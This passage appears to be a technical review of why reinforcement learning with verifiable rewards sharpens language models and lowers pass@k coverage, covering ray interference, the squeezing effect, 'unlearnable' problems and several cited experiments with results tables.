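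Nguyen and colleagues also simulated a small softmax model with 50 actions. When the starting probabilities were nearly uniform, maximum likelihood and REINFORCE both raised the probabilities of the two correct actions, but maximum likelihood raised them far more. When the starting distribution had a few sharp peaks, as a pretrained language model's does, maximum likelihood made the two correct actions equally likely within ten updates, while REINFORCE favoured the one that was already more likely.

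This comparison changes two things at once. Maximum likelihood gets a list of correct answers from outside the model, and the list gives each answer equal weight. If the list contained the common solution six times as often as the rare one, maximum likelihood would reproduce that six-to-one ratio.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same softmax update, but their proof covers only exact gradient ascent on expected reward alone, with one logit per outcome. It doesn't support their conclusion that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, regularization or optimization algorithm. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties add terms that the proof leaves out, and natural policy gradient keeps the ratio between equally good answers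 fixed. They also describe the divergence as exponential, but by their own equation the divergence between equally good answers slows down as J approaches 1.

Their remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, targets the factor π_i directly. It divides each outcome's reward by the current probability of that outcome, and treats this probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The logit then moves by

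r_i − π_i R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. In the three-output example R = 2, and the changes are again −0.2, +0.8 and −0.6. With rewards of 1 and 0, the method thus gives the same average update as maximum likelihood on a complete list of correct answers, but without needing the list. Sinha and colleagues prove that under exact gradient ascent, each outcome's probability converges to its share of the total reward.

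In practice, nobody knows the exact probability of an outcome. Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, uses the outcome's frequency within the group and sets a minimum value to avoid enormous rewards. They tested it with Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on tasks where a program can list every valid answer. The table shows the share of valid answers that turned up in samples from the trained model:

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
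|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but each task had only 39 or 50 training problems, and the gains varied irregularly with the settings. On the causal graphs, a group size of 16 gave the 43.9% in the table, while a group size of 32 with the same minimum gave 25.6%. In a drug-design task, the method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict quality threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method.

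IPS-GRPO needs outcomes that a program can tell apart, which limits its use in mathematics. If the outcome is the final number, all correct rollouts have the same outcome, however different their reasoning. Scaling then multiplies all their rewards by the same factor, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels. To protect different solution methods, someone would have to supply a way of classifying them. IPS-GRPO showed a related limit in an experiment on a grid, where it kept visiting two equally good destinations while GRPO settled on one, but still collapsed onto a few of the paths to each.

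### Reinforcing what the model already knows

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023) focuses on the baseline instead. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objects that standard updates keep reinforcing an action long after its value is known. In his example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The baseline is a running estimate of the average reward, simplified here to equal the latest reward. Whenever "wedding" follows "party", its advantage is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Whenever "party" follows "wedding", its advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Although both rewards are already known, the logit of "wedding" keeps rising and its probability approaches 1.

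The argument applies to RLVR even with a perfect baseline. A correct output has an advantage of 1 − J, which stays positive as long as the model sometimes fails, no matter how often it has already written that solution.

Turner proposes subtracting the predicted reward of the chosen action instead of the average reward. Once the prediction is accurate, the update is zero. In the simple case, each logit rises by a total equal to its action's reward, so "wedding" ends at a probability of about 0.62. In the three-output example, both correct logits would rise by 1, which preserves the 6-to-1 ratio between the correct solutions. Their probabilities would end at 0.740 and 0.123, and the model would still give the wrong answer 13.6% of the time. Larger rewards would lower that percentage, but not to zero.

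Readers raised two main objections in the comments on *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. The first was that the baseline fluctuates because of the learning rate in the example, and that the real cause of collapse is too little exploration. Turner replied that his version converges even with a constant learning rate. The second was that a system that has found the best action should nearly always take it. The second objection is a good reason to suppress wrong answers, and so points to a real drawback of Turner's proposal, but it isn't a reason to prefer one correct answer to another.

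The experimental support is thin. Einhorn trained a tiny transformer to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against its own previous move. PPO quickly settled on the best strategy. Turner's version kept a mixture of strategies, but the results varied between runs, and the model may have been drifting toward random play. A planned comparison on pretrained language models failed because the models never learned to play the text adventure used as the task. Turner now thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he believed when he wrote the argument.

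### Counting every solution

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested real language models on Countdown, a number puzzle in which a program can list every solution. The player combines three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 work. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also examined a public series of checkpoints from someone else's GRPO run. They drew 320 samples per problem, on 150 held-out problems for PPO and 135 for GRPO, and measured *solution coverage*, the share of a problem's distinct solutions that appeared at least once.

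| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

The base model rarely formatted its answers correctly, so Zhou and Li measure the decline in solution coverage starting at step 50. Coverage fell by 67% under PPO, ending just above the base model's level, and by 43% under GRPO.

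Some of the decline under PPO came from 33 problems that the model stopped solving, even with 2,048 samples each. But solution coverage also fell from 0.564 to 0.286 on the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, so it was losing alternative solutions even to problems it could still solve.

The model rarely started these alternatives anymore, but it could still finish them. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation. In 28 of these groups, the model had found solutions at step 50 but found none in 320 samples at step 275. When given only the opening, such as "4 ×", the step-275 model completed a valid solution in that group 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model. Asking for a different method barely helped, raising solution coverage from 0.111 to 0.125. Mixing some of the step-50 weights back into the later layers raised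 coverage to 0.152 without lowering pass@1.

Training may drop an opening because it fails more often, not only because it is rare. Zhou and Li show that the preference for an opening changes by its probability times the difference between its completion rate and the average rate, so both factors affect the change. When given the opening, the model completed the abandoned groups 12.9 percentage points less often than the groups it kept, but the uncertainty interval was wide and included zero.

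Zhou and Li also fine-tuned a similar model on solutions from the solver. It reached a solution coverage of 0.709 and a pass@1 of 0.333, while the last GRPO checkpoint had a coverage of 0.268 and a pass@1 of 0.429. Training on eight solutions per problem instead of one raised coverage from 0.471 to 0.766. Accurate models can therefore keep many solutions. However, the fine-tuned model learned from the solver's list of solutions, which the GRPO model was not given, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling.

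### When a lost solution matters

Losing an alternative is harmless if the remaining solution works and the user only needs one. Zhou and Li describe a word problem about cookies that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved by working backwards in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. After reinforcement learning, none of 64 attempts used that approach, but all the models they tested could still solve the problem. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the share of distinct solutions among this model's samples fell from 0.780 to 0.444, while pass@64 hardly changed (0.754 to 0.760).

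The loss is more serious when variety is the goal, as in the search for drug molecules or competing hypotheses. It also matters when a model keeps favouring one method on problems where only another works. Suppose a model has two methods and uses the second in 10% of its attempts. On a problem where the first always fails and the second succeeds half the time, the model has a 96% chance of finding a solution within 64 attempts. If training on other problems cuts the second method's share to 0.1%, that chance falls to 3%. Nguyen and colleagues report a similar case, in which Qwen models stopped reasoning in code even though it had worked better on one of the test sets.

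The solution reinforced most need not be the soundest either. Suppose the common solution in the three-output example were a flawed shortcut that happened to give the right number, and the rare one were a valid derivation. The shortcut's logit would still rise by 0.18 and the derivation's by 0.03. The model would become more accurate on this problem while learning a method that fails on others.

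## Why would hard problems get worse instead of standing still?

Weak learning signal explains why a model is slow to improve on a hard problem, but it doesn't explain why the model would get worse at it. Imagine that a problem had its own parameters, which affected nothing else. Exact gradient ascent moves them in the direction ∇J, so for small steps the success probability changes at a rate of

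dJ/dt = ∇J · ∇J = |∇J|²

which can't be negative. When the model almost never solves the problem, this rate is close to zero and the success probability stays put.

Unlucky samples can't make the model worse at an isolated problem either. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so if every complete answer again has its own logit, the update leaves the logits of all unsampled answers unchanged. It raises the logits of the correct answers in the group and lowers those of the wrong ones. The total probability of a correct answer therefore rises, or stays the same if all the rewards were equal. Any decline must come from something this isolated case leaves out.

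### Other problems pull on the same parameters

A language model uses one set of parameters for every problem. Schaul and colleagues showed what this can do in a very small setting, with two problems and two possible answers, A and B. Problem 1 needs A and problem 2 needs B. The model has three parameters: θ₁ affects only problem 1, θ₂ affects only problem 2, and θ₃ is a general preference for A over B. With σ for the function that turns a logit into a probability, the two success probabilities are

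J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)

J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

Write g₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). Policy gradient on J₁ + J₂ moves θ₁ at a rate of g₁, θ₂ at g₂ and θ₃ at g₁ − g₂. This gives

dJ₁/dt = g₁(2g₁ − g₂)

dJ₂/dt = g₂(2g₂ − g₁)

Suppose the model solves problem 1 half the time and problem 2 in 5% of attempts, so that g₁ = 0.25 and g₂ = 0.0475. Problem 2's own parameter rises at 0.0475, but the shared preference for A rises at 0.2025. The logit of problem 2 therefore falls at 0.155, and J₂ falls at 0.007. The same calculation works for the other learning rules:

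| Learning rule | Change in J₁ | Change in J₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | +0.113 | −0.007 |
| GRPO, very large groups | +0.196 | −0.003 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | +0.203 | −0.011 |
| Supervised | +0.013 | +0.067 |

Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, and most of it returns when groups are small. Supervised training has the same conflict over θ₃, yet both problems improve, because the problem the model has learned less well has the larger signal. When supervised training does lower a success probability in this model, it lowers the one for the better-learned problem.

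Schaul and colleagues call a state *winner-take-all* if an update improves performance on one problem while performance on all the others stalls or declines. Under policy gradient, performance on problem 2 declines whenever g₁ is more than twice g₂. When both success probabilities are small, this roughly means the model solves problem 1 more than twice as often as problem 2. For GRPO with very large groups, the factor is four instead of two.

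The same reasoning applies to any two problems. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between their gradients, the rate of change of J₂ is

dJ₂/dt = |∇J₂|² + ρ |∇J₁| |∇J₂|

The first term contains problem 2's own gradient squared, while the second contains it only once, so the second term dominates as that gradient shrinks. If two gradients differ in length only through the factor p(1 − p), and a problem at p = 0.001 is trained alongside one at p = 0.5, any ρ below −0.004 makes the harder problem decline under policy gradient. In the two-problem model, ρ is −0.5. A slightly positive ρ would help the hard problem just as easily. When a problem's own signal is this weak, its success probability depends almost entirely on the side effects of other updates.

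The decline is temporary in this model. As J₁ approaches 1, g₁ vanishes and problem 2 no longer has any competition. From the starting point above, J₂ falls from 0.05 to about 0.021 over the first 17 units of training time, when J₁ is about 0.96. It then recovers slowly and reaches 0.5 after about 60 units. A model trained on problem 2 alone would reach 0.5 in about 12 units.

Schaul and colleagues prove that training has only one stable end point, where the model always solves both problems. The points where it always solves one and never the other are saddle points, where training slows sharply before eventually moving away. They call this pattern *ray interference*. Their analysis predicts a long plateau followed by recovery, so ray interference can explain a permanent loss only if training stops too early or something else prevents the recovery.

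The effect requires both interference between the problems and a link between how well the model does and how much it learns. Using separate networks for the two problems removes the interference. Supervised training, or sampling answers uniformly at random, breaks the link. Random sampling works here because a random choice between two answers is right half the time. Random text would almost never solve a competition problem, so that remedy wouldn't work for language model training.

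The plateaus get worse as the number of problems grows. With eight problems and eight answers, the model typically learned about three and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues offer two explanations. The last problems have spent the longest time getting worse, and each step of progress on them disturbs what the model has already learned, so later updates partly undo that progress. They caution that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning.

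The main weakness of the example is that it assumes a conflict, because the shared parameter helps one problem exactly as much as it hurts the other. Two mathematics problems may well need the same skills. Nguyen and colleagues apply the winner-take-all idea to RLVR and report negative interference between mathematics problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on just one easy and one hard problem.

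When trained on the hard problem alone, the model often earned no reward until it succeeded once by luck, and then it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem slowed this process considerably. An equally easy problem with similar wording did much less harm, although the paper describes its effect as a slight help in one place and a delay in another. Both results fit the idea that the angle between the problems' gradients matters as well as the difference in difficulty.

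Qu and colleagues also trained on larger sets. Their 256 hard problems were ones on which the model had failed in all 128 attempts, and the table shows how often it solved them after training:

| Training set | pass@1 on the hard problems | pass@16 on the hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.57% | 7.42% |
| Hard problems only | 13.55% | 32.89% |
| Hard problems and 256 easy ones | 8.22% | 23.81% |
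| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.24% | 25.12% |

Easy problems slowed learning on the hard ones but did not reverse it, since every trained model still did better on the hard problems than the untrained model. Part of the slowdown may be dilution, because hard problems get fewer rollouts in a mixed batch of fixed size. Dilution is a poorer explanation for why pass@32 on the hard set levelled off with 256 easy problems added but kept rising without them.

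### Rare solutions can vanish before the model samples them

Recovery in the two-problem model depends on exact averages. However low J₂ falls, problem 2 still contributes a small expected gradient, which eventually reverses the decline. A real run samples only a few rollouts, and if none of them is correct, the problem contributes no gradient.

Zhou uses this difference to explain lost problems. The explanation divides the base model's answers to a problem into two families, or *modes*: correct answers, with total probability w, and wrong answers, with probability 1 − w. Training with exact averages would increase the correct share whenever w is above zero, even with a KL penalty. Zhou therefore concludes that finite samples must be what causes problems to be lost.

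When w is 0.002, about 98% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so the problem almost never affects the update. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters and making the model's output less varied. If these changes make correct answers even rarer before one is sampled, training may never reinforce them.

Suppose drift multiplies a problem's success probability by 0.9 between visits, and each visit draws eight rollouts. The chance that a correct rollout never appears, however long training runs, is about 0.03% if the success probability starts at 0.1, 45% if it starts at 0.01, and 85% if it starts at 0.002. Without drift, a correct rollout would eventually appear in all three cases. With 64 rollouts per visit, the last two figures fall to 0.2% and 28%. The 10% decline is arbitrary, and a single success may not stop the problem from getting harder, because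 its effect still has to outweigh the drift.

Zhou doesn't model the race itself and instead makes an assumption about how it ends. If w is above some threshold, the model commits entirely to the correct family, and if w is below it, entirely to the wrong one. The change in pass@k is then

(1 − w)^k if the model commits to the correct answers

−[1 − (1 − w)^k] if it commits to the wrong ones

For a problem with w = 0.01, committing to the wrong answers lowers pass@1 by only 0.01 but lowers pass@256 by 0.92. In this account, that difference produces pass@k inversion. The formula describes the effects of commitment after it happens. Zhou says the formula doesn't prove that GRPO must commit in this way, and the study doesn't follow individual problems across checkpoints to see whether they cross a threshold.

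This account makes different predictions from a general loss of variety. Losses should concentrate among boundary problems, because the model samples enough successes on easier ones and has nothing to lose on impossible ones. Zhou reports this pattern. Raising the sampling temperature after training should not bring the lost solutions back, but importing solutions from another model should. If chance determines which problems the model samples a success on in time, runs with different random seeds should lose partly different problems.

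Finite sampling can't cause the loss on its own, because in the isolated problem a run of all-wrong groups would leave the success probability unchanged. Zhou's account needs drift from another source, possibly ray interference. Interference would push the success probability down, and small groups would remove the weak signal that could otherwise bring it back up.

### Penalties on wrong answers

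Training also moves probability away from wrong answers. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that much of it goes to whichever other answer the model already favours, right or wrong. They call this the *squeezing effect*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The squeezing effect explains why long DPO training on pairs collected in advance lowered the probability of both answers, and of every similar answer the researchers tracked.

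The effect comes from the softmax function. To penalise an answer, the update lowers its logit and raises each of the other logits in proportion to that answer's probability. Take a problem with three wrong answers and one correct one, and penalise a single wrong answer with a step of size 1:

| Answer | Before | After a penalty on C | After a penalty on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer A | 0.70 | 0.811 | 0.589 |
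| Wrong answer B | 0.23 | 0.166 | 0.329 |
| Wrong answer C | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| Correct answer | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

Penalising the unlikely answer C cuts the correct answer's probability by about 40%, even though the update doesn't target the correct answer directly. Nearly all the lost probability goes to A, the most likely answer. Penalising A instead raises the correct answer's probability slightly.

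For small steps there is a simple rule. The log-probability of a rare answer changes in proportion to

(its own probability) + (the penalised answer's probability) − S

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers, 0.546 in this example. S is also the average probability of an answer that the model samples. A rare answer thus tends to lose when the penalised answer is less likely than a typical sample, and to gain when it is more likely. This agrees with the trends that Ren and Sutherland describe. Squeezing is strongest when the penalised answer is already improbable and when the model strongly prefers one answer.

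On-policy sampling mostly protects against this, because training then penalises answers the model is likely to write. If every sampled answer received the same penalty, the changes to the logits would cancel exactly on average. More generally, REINFORCE without a baseline never penalises a wrong answer, and adding a baseline doesn't change the average update. So penalties can't make a hard problem worse when the averages are exact.

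Nguyen and colleagues argue that on-policy penalties behave much like those in DPO: the answer that is already most likely gains the most probability, whether or not it is correct. This squeezing can happen in a single update, but their argument doesn't hold on average. Squeezing can still do harm where the averaging fails. If an algorithm makes several updates on one batch, it may keep penalising an answer that has already become unlikely, although the usual cap on probability ratios limits this. PPO uses a learned baseline instead of one computed from the group, so it can penalise a wrong answer without rewarding a correct one in the same update.

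Language models also write token by token, which matters even for GRPO. Suppose one rollout in a group tries an unusual method and fails, while others succeed with the usual one. After they diverge, only the failed rollout provides a signal about how to continue the unusual method. The update penalises its tokens, with no successful rollout of that method to offset the penalty, and a rare correct continuation may lose probability to a common wrong one. These changes average out over many groups, but the model may try the unusual method only a few times in a whole run.

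Two works extend the analysis to GRPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a score for each token, meant to identify harmful tokens before the update. *SPS* (2026) argues that a deeper cause of the loss of variety during training is squeezing, which keeps shifting probability to tokens that already dominate. If penalties are responsible for hard problems getting worse, the base model's most common mistakes should replace the lost solutions, and training only on correct rollouts should stop the decline. Ray interference would still occur under that training, since it needs no penalties.

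### Hard problems that resist correct answers

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many hard problems that don't improve even when the model has enough correct rollouts to learn from, contrary to what the explanations so far suggest. They called a training problem *unlearnable* if the model initially solved it in less than 10% of attempts, produced at least one correct rollout during training, and still solved it in less than 10% of attempts once the model's validation score had stopped improving. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted only problems that met the definition in every run.

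| Outcome | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct rollout during training | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |

The figures are shares of the hard problems, and they don't add up to 100% because some problems had different outcomes in different runs. A shortage of samples would explain the neglect in the first row, but not the unlearnable problems.

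Chen, He and Zhao tried several ways to strengthen the signal, mainly with the smallest model. In one run, they gave every problem exactly one correct and seven wrong rollouts per update, reusing earlier successes when there was no new one. This slowed progress on the learnable problems, but the gap between them and the unlearnable problems remained. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64 rollouts, hardly raised the reward. Neither loosening the cap on probability ratios nor removing the KL penalty helped. Correct rollouts on unlearnable problems were also at least as probable under the starting model as those on other problems, so suppression of unusually rare text doesn't explain the failure.

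The researchers even fine-tuned the model on correct solutions from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. It improved on the easy and learnable problems but not on the unlearnable ones. Since supervised training removes the factor of p, this is the strongest evidence that the cause isn't just a shortage of successes. But a model with half a billion parameters may be too weak for some of the unlearnable problems, and the fine-tuning set included only 200 of them.

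Chen, He and Zhao next found that the gradients of easy problems pointed in similar directions, while those of unlearnable problems had little in common with any others, including one another. The unlearnable problems' gradients seem to be unrelated to the rest, rather than opposed to them as in the two-problem model, so progress on other problems doesn't help with them.

Training on close variants of unlearnable problems did little to improve the model's results on the originals. One unlearnable problem is to find the positive integer x for which x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379². Five variants with the same structure but different numbers or notation had a gradient similarity of only 0.30 with the original, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Training on the steps of a solution as separate problems also did little for the originals, although the model learned those steps well.

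The study also looked for interference between correct and wrong rollouts. On unlearnable problems their gradients stayed closely aligned, which Chen, He and Zhao take as an indication that the two don't conflict. That holds only if the gradients include the sign of the advantage. If they don't, alignment means that raising the probability of correct rollouts and lowering that of wrong ones largely cancel out, which would be interference. The interference reading fits better with the learnable problems, where the two sets of gradients came to oppose each other as the model improved.

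Many of the correct rollouts were also correct only by accident. In one example, the model was asked for the volume of a region in space. It mistook the region for a flat square, computed an area of 256, multiplied it by an unexplained 1/8, and got the right answer, 32. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers, it gave lower scores on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training. For unlearnable problems, the measured success probability therefore overstates how often the model finds a solution worth reinforcing.

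Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the model represents these problems poorly before reinforcement learning begins. As evidence, they show that two Llama models with extra training on 20 billion tokens had more similar gradients on hard problems than the original. They did not test whether those models then learned more of the hard problems. In longer runs, the reward did rise sharply on some of these "unlearnable" problems, but the validation score fell, which looks more like memorisation than the late recovery that ray interference predicts.

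## Does this happen when language models are trained?

In experiments on open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on a single attempt nearly always rises during RLVR, but pass@k with k in the several hundreds often ends below the base model's. This fall in coverage is much better supported by evidence than any explanation for it.

### Base models catch up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, and later studies build on or dispute that comparison. They used models that other groups had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, including Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled each trained model and its base model with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. They drew 128 samples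 per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two small competition sets, AMC23 and AIME24.

The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two models trained with other recipes, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were almost 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME24 at k = 1 but fell behind as k grew. The base models also overtook the trained ones on coding and on questions about images.

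A model can guess a numerical answer, and a lucky guess becomes more likely as k grows. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had written at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. On AIME24, the base model had done so for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the coding results, since a program rarely passes a set of tests by luck.

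Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once. After training, it solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, a trained model lost four and gained one. Some of these differences could be due to chance. A problem with a success probability of 0.001 has a 64% chance of being solved in 1,024 attempts, so two tests of the same model would also disagree about some problems. If losses and gains were equally likely, all four AIME24 disagreements would be losses one time in 16.

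The controlled runs are more informative. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others. They used groups of eight and no KL penalty. The table shows percentages for GRPO:

| Checkpoint | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
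| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By step 450, coverage of the test problems had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of this loss came after step 150. From then on, the model gained 3.2 points on a single attempt and lost 4.4 points at 256 attempts.

The choice of algorithm made some difference. Yue and colleagues also trained the model with five other algorithms, and pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% (DAPO) and 69.7% (Reinforce++). PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ matched or slightly exceeded the base model. The GRPO figures in this comparison come from step 150, so the comparison may not include losses that appear later. Still, it shows that large gains in single-attempt accuracy are possible with almost no loss of coverage.

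The model never trains on the test problems, so a shortage of correct rollouts on them can't be the direct cause of their drop in coverage. Changes made for the training problems must have carried over through the shared parameters. Coverage fell by 2.9 points on the training problems, which supply their own training signal, and by 5.2 points on the test problems.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's pass@k is lower just because its answers are less random. They raised its temperature until its output had about the same entropy, a measure of randomness, as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, as Zhou's account of lost solutions predicts. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight also raised pass@128 a little, but not to the base model's level. However, that run stopped after 220 steps, and coverage falls with longer training,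 so part of the improvement may come from stopping early.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce coverage. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every k. This comparison changes both the source and quality of the solutions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. In general, Yue and colleagues compare the results of whole training recipes, which can show that coverage fell but not why.

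### Measuring interference during a run

Nguyen and colleagues tried to observe the cause during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using groups of eight responses and no KL penalty.

Their basic quantity is the *per-step influence*. Suppose the model makes one update for answer y to problem x. The influence on answer y′ to another problem x′ is the change in its log-probability:

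Δ log π(y′|x′) = log π_after(y′|x′) − log π_before(y′|x′) ≈ η · A(x, y) · K

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the gradients ∇log π(y|x) and ∇log π(y′|x′). If K is negative, reinforcing y makes y′ less likely.

Computing K for many pairs of answers in a large model takes too much computation, so the researchers tracked averages. Before training, the base model wrote four answers to each training problem. *Interference* is the average influence of an update on the correct answers among these, and *negative interference* means the update made them less likely. A second measure, the *strength of influence*, averages the squared change over both correct and wrong answers.

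During training, interference became more negative and the strength of influence grew. Pass@256, averaged over four benchmarks, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. To connect these trends, Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints from a run. They took the earlier checkpoint's correct answers to test problems and measured how much less likely the later checkpoint was to produce them. They describe the correlation between this drop and the fall in pass@128 as strong.

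This correlation doesn't establish that interference lowers coverage. Both quantities change steadily as training proceeds, so checkpoints that are further apart will tend to show more of each, whatever the connection between them. The interference score also mixes two effects. Let J and J′ be the success probabilities on one problem at the earlier and later checkpoints. If one uses the log-probabilities of complete answers, the average change over correct answers from the earlier checkpoint is exactly

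ln(J′/J) − KL(correct answers before‖correct answers after)

The second term compares how the two checkpoints divide probability among the correct answers only. Suppose a model has ten correct answers to a problem, each with a probability of 0.05, so its success probability J is 0.5. Training raises one of them to 0.9 and lowers the other nine to 0.01 each. J is now 0.99, but the score is 0.68 − 1.84 = −1.16. Strongly negative interference can appear on a problem the model has just mastered, purely because the alternative solutions became less likely.

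The collection of answers is also a poor way to study hard problems. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, four answers have only a 4% chance of including a correct one, so the score mostly reflects problems that the base model already solved fairly often.

Another measurement, *perplexity*, is more informative about difficulty. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low for text to which a model assigns high probability. Nguyen and colleagues used problems from MATH500, a 500-problem test set, to compare those on which accuracy rose during training with those on which it fell. The base model's perplexity on correct answers was lower for the problems on which accuracy rose. This is what one would expect if training favours solutions that were already likely.

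Part of the split could be an artefact, because the researchers sorted the problems by an outcome estimated from samples. A hard problem on which the base model got lucky will tend to look worse in a second test, even without training. The trained models' answers also became steadily more likely under the base model, which is evidence of sharpening. Yue and colleagues had seen the same in answers to two AIME24 problems.

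### Gains and losses across benchmarks

The next table shows Nguyen and colleagues' GRPO results before and after training, in per cent. The last column uses a large k, such as 256 on Minerva.

| Model | Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@k at large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 9.7 → 15.2 | 75.9 → 67.8 |
| | AIME 2025 | 4.5 → 8.5 | 67.8 → 64.1 |
| | MATH500 | 58.8 → 72.7 | 95.6 → 95.0 |
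| | Minerva | 16.8 → 24.0 | 70.7 → 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 16.9 → 28.0 | 81.8 → 84.8 |
| | AIME 2025 | 7.0 → 14.1 | 67.6 → 58.6 |
| | MATH500 | 59.7 → 80.4 | 96.0 → 92.8 |
| | Minerva | 11.6 → 29.4 | 66.9 → 60.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 3.5 → 11.8 | 53.7 → 49.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 48.2 → 25.3 |
| | MATH500 | 26.6 → 54.1 | 91.4 → 88.2 |
| | Minerva | 8.3 → 15.8 | 49.3 → 50.7 |

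Single-attempt accuracy rose in all twelve rows, while coverage fell in ten and rose slightly in two. In those two, the 7-billion-parameter model's coverage rose by less than one of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and Llama's rose by about four of the 272 problems on Minerva. Some of the losses were just as small, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss of three problems on MATH500. The largest was Llama's loss of about seven of the 30 problems on AIME 2025.

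The reward Nguyen and colleagues used complicates these results. It gave +1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for any other wrong answer. Suppose all eight rollouts on a hard problem are wrong, but six are in the required format. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, this group would contribute nothing to training. Under their scheme, the six each get an advantage of about +0.54 and the other two get −1.62, so the model learns to put its wrong answers in the required format on problems it can't solve.

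This effect fades once nearly every answer has the right format. But an answer that reached the length limit before stating its result would also have received −1, which may have discouraged long attempts at hard problems. The runs are therefore not a clean test of the idea that success on hard problems declines because they provide no training signal. The researchers' remedy, SELF, kept more coverage than GRPO, but it changes both the choice of training problems and the penalty, so its result doesn't identify the cause either.

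Their best example of a lost ability comes from Minerva. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in prose. At the start, prose was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva. As training went on, the models used code less, and their accuracy on the Minerva problems suited to code dropped.

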